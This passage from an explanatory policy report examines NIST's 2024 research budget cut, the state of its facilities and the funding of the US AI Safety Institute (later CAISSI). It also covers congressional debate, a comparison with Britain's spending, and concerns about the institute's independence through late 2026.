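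The House Science Committee reported that it voted 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026 for the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would write the center into law, so that a future administration could not simply close it, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the existing ceiling, though this would only be a target for appropriators.

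Obernolte, who had co-led the House letter in 2024, sponsored the bill but called its funding level "insufficient" for the work the center would have to do. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favored more than $20 million but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

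By November the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which used Trump's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political influence on the center's findings, while others thought the connection might bring it more money.

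The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In its 2027 budget submission, NIST had used the number of published reports to measure what the extra money would buy, and projected eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

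## What the cut did at NIST, and how people judged it

NIST learned its 2024 budget in March, more than five months into the fiscal year, and had to save about $33 million on research in the remaining months. Laurie Locascio, the agency's director, told the House Science Committee on 22 May 2024 that NIST had frozen hiring, cut the number of students and postdocs, and scaled back some programs, according to Taylor's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024).

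### Where the savings came from

The late date largely determined what NIST could cut. In written answers after the hearing, NIST (2024) explained that the savings had to come from uncommitted money that did not pay for staff, such as grants, contracts and travel. Grants and similar awards were to provide $12.3 million of the $33 million. NIST also protected the areas Congress had named as priorities in its explanatory statements, including critical and emerging technologies, so only a few programs were left to cut.

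One of them was a forensic science center, led by Iowa State University, that develops statistical methods for evaluating evidence. NIST had funded nine of ten planned years and canceled the last, worth $3.8 million. The agency told the committee that the decision was "solely due to budgetary reductions" and had nothing to do with the center's performance.

Much of the other damage was new work that NIST did not start. Locascio said the agency had paused additions to its core standards program, new standards for electric vehicles, and new capacity for clinical and biological standards (FedScoop, *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*, 2024). NIST also told Haley Stevens that it had been unable to increase biotechnology spending.

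NIST's best-known failure that spring began before the cut. The agency runs the National Vulnerability Database, which organizations around the world use to find and fix known flaws in their software. It scaled back its processing of new entries in February 2024, a month before the law passed, and thousands of flaws piled up. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the stopgap spending bills that came before the law.

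The cut did make it harder to fund the database's rescue. NIST made up to $8.5 million a year available for it and confirmed that the money came from the reduced research budget. To pay for this, the agency did less work on standards and testing for federal identity cards, limited grants to universities, and sent fewer people to standards meetings.

NIST had avoided layoffs by May. By then, House Republicans were proposing to cut its budget by another 6 percent for 2025. When Lofgren asked whether that would mean losing staff, Locascio said the agency would "have to consider that". Congress instead kept NIST's own funding flat in 2025.

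AI work fared better than most. Locascio told the committee that NIST was "on target to meet all" of the executive order's deadlines, and the AI Safety Institute had added five people to its leadership the month before, despite the hiring freeze. She also said NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, well below the $10 million Congress allowed, but she did not say whether the $6 million covered the whole year. She said continuing the institute's work without more money would be "very, very tough".

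### Buildings that were already failing

NIST's buildings were in bad condition long before 2024. According to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), 63 percent of the research facilities on NIST's two campuses failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. NIST's outside advisory committee had warned Congress about the problem for 20 years and called the state of funding "alarming" in 2002.

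In 2018 heavy rain and a burst pipe flooded the underground chamber that holds NIST's Kibble balance, the instrument it uses to calibrate the kilogram. Repairs took until March 2023, according to Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST's crumbling facilities* (2023). A leaking roof in Boulder destroyed an electron microscope that would cost $2.5 million to replace. At the headquarters in Gaithersburg, hot-water pipes failed 13 times in 11 months and flooded 40 percent of the offices. *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reports that Locascio told NIST's advisers in February 2023 that she had not used her office since November and was "camping out in different places".

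Skip Vaughn, NIST's chief facilities officer, estimated that these problems cost the agency $138 million worth of research a year, more than four times the 2024 cut to research funding. He based the figure on the salaries of affected staff and the time they lost. The estimate is plausible, though Vaughn was arguing for more money. It equals about 15 percent of NIST's own research budget in 2023, and staff told the National Academies that they lost between 10 and 40 percent of their productivity, typically 20 percent.

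The repair backlog also predates the cut. The National Academies put it at $834 million, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities 'Well Overdue' for Modernization, Report Says*, and NIST's figure for fiscal year 2023 was more than $1.1 billion.

The 2024 law slowed repairs to NIST's buildings. The National Academies had endorsed a plan to spend $300 million to $400 million a year on major construction for 12 years, plus $120 million to $150 million a year to stop the buildings from getting worse. The $130 million NIST received for 2023 was within that second range, though none of it was for major construction. The $87.8 million for 2024 was below the range.

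The administration had requested about $260 million for 2024, including $50 million to renovate the central utility plant. In its 2025 request, NIST was still asking for money to start renovating the Gaithersburg plant, and also for rooftop guardrails. Research cuts can affect maintenance too, because the laboratories pay 31 percent of their budgets into a fund that covers administrative costs and part of the upkeep.

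### Who lawmakers blamed

Leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee regretted the cut but disagreed about who was responsible. Lofgren told FedScoop that Republicans had forced a choice between the cuts and a government shutdown, and had handed America's competitive edge to China "on a silver platter". Stevens called the cuts a "self-inflicted wound" and said responsibility lay "solely" with Republicans. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, said he was "disappointed in these funding levels" but that the fiscal situation required difficult decisions.

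Stevens overstated her case, because the House Republican draft had not proposed cutting NIST's own research, and the spending caps on which Lucas based his defense did not require such a cut.

Neither explanation accounts for the earmarks. Thomas reported that more than a year before the cut, a NIST official had suggested that earmarks took up money that could otherwise go to the agency's own projects. NIST also had to administer the earmarked grants and audit the projects without extra money.

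Lofgren also blamed Congress for the condition of NIST's buildings. She said at the May hearing that "Congress has not funded any real solutions" to the maintenance problem, and that some staff were in real danger as a result. The neglect dates back to at least 2002.

### Whether the institute had enough money

After Congress published the spending agreement, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists asked in Axios how NIST, with a smaller budget, was supposed to carry out its duties from both Congress and the executive order. Joseph Hoefer, who led AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, called the funding level a "huge setback".

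NIST met the order's most visible deadlines despite the cut, but most of these were for reports and guidelines, which a small team can write. Testing each new generation of AI models is a continuing expense. For 2025 the administration requested $50 million for AI at NIST, and Lucas asked the agency to justify what he called the institute's "$50 million price tag". NIST replied that $40.1 million would go to the institute and the rest to AI work in its laboratories. The institute was starting with a pilot program to test advanced models before release, and needed the money to make such testing reliable and routine.

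The four senators who had asked for the first $10 million were more positive. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, they said the institute would help ensure that AI reflected "shared democratic values" and supported American industry.

On 23 April 2024, more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked congressional appropriators to provide the full increase the administration wanted for AI at NIST in 2025. In their letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), they welcomed the $10 million but wrote that the overall budget cut created "major operational challenges". They also described how researchers relied on makeshift repairs, citing a March Washington Post article headlined "This agency is tasked with keeping AI safe. Its offices are crumbling".

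The signers rarely agree on AI policy. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir signed, and so did the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

### The comparison with Britain

Supporters of more funding often pointed to Britain's institute. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compared the total funding each country had announced. The center was an advocacy group and had signed the April letter.

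Comparing the British and American totals exaggerates the difference, because they cover different periods. Britain had secured £100 million for its institute until 2030, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. At about $1.27 to the pound, that is nearly 13 times the $10 million Congress allowed for a single year. Spread evenly over six years, it is about $21 million a year, roughly twice the American maximum and three and a half times the $6 million Locascio mentioned.

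But an even spread may understate Britain's spending. In the same week as Locascio's testimony, the British government announced up to £8.5 million in grants for outside researchers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. That is about $10.8 million, more than the American institute could spend in total that year from NIST's regular budget, though such grants can run for several years.

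The most direct comparison is the Associated Press' one-eighth figure from late 2026, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year, far more than an even share of £100 million. The American figure leaves out AI research elsewhere at NIST, but even the agency's entire AI budget for 2026, $56.0 million, was smaller than the implied British budget. Britain was therefore spending much more by 2026, but the size of the gap in 2024 is uncertain.

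### Doubts about the institute

Some of the institute's supporters in Congress were wary of the research it might fund. On 14 December 2023 Lucas, Lofgren, Stevens, Jay Obernolte and two other members of the House Science Committee wrote to Locascio about plans to give grants to outside organizations. They called findings in AI safety research "often self-referential" and said expert criticism had not improved them, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. The lawmakers worried that NIST might pay for invalid test methods or for research that companies kept secret, and asked for a briefing on how it would choose recipients.

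They were asking for scientific standards and did not oppose the institute. Lofgren, Stevens and Obernolte requested an additional $10 million for it two months later. In May, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who had also signed the December letter, told Locascio that the institute's direction was ambiguous and that it might focus on threats to human existence and neglect harms that AI was already causing. Locascio promised that it would focus on "safety science" and on testing language models.

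Lucas worried mainly that AI would crowd out NIST's other work. At the May hearing, he praised the agency's AI program but said its resources were "spread exceptionally thin" and that new duties might take attention away from core programs. Locascio responded by asking for more money. She told the committee it would let the institute operate without taking resources from NIST's other AI research, according to Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024).

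The institute caused little of the budget pressure in 2024. Its $6 million was less than a fifth of the research cut, and less than NIST made available to rescue the vulnerability database. But NIST protected emerging technologies, so most of the savings came from the rest of its research, which is close to what Lucas feared. His concern looks stronger after the 2026 budget, in which NIST increased funding for AI and greatly reduced it for core measurement science.

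Another concern is that a poorly funded institute would depend on the companies it was supposed to test. More money would help the institute hire its own staff and build its own tests, but it would still have no power to make companies hand over their models. OpenAI and Anthropic let it evaluate theirs by agreement.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon lobbied for a larger NIST budget. They may have preferred a voluntary standards body to a regulator, but public funding would also have made the institute less reliant on their help. There seems to be no public evidence that a company influenced the institute's test results.

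Few people, if any, seem to have publicly argued in 2024 that the institute should get no money. McBride (2024) came closest, warning in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* that involvement in AI regulation could damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. As an early sign, McBride cited a report, based on anonymous sources, that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's integrity. McBride's objection concerns what NIST should do and whom it should hire, and a larger budget would not address it.

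Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote in November 2024 that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or a form of "big tech censorship". But he also said in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* that NIST had many admirers in both parties. The Trump administration kept the institute and dropped "safety" from its name. In November 2026, the renamed center's informal reporting to the White House raised McBride's concern about neutrality again.
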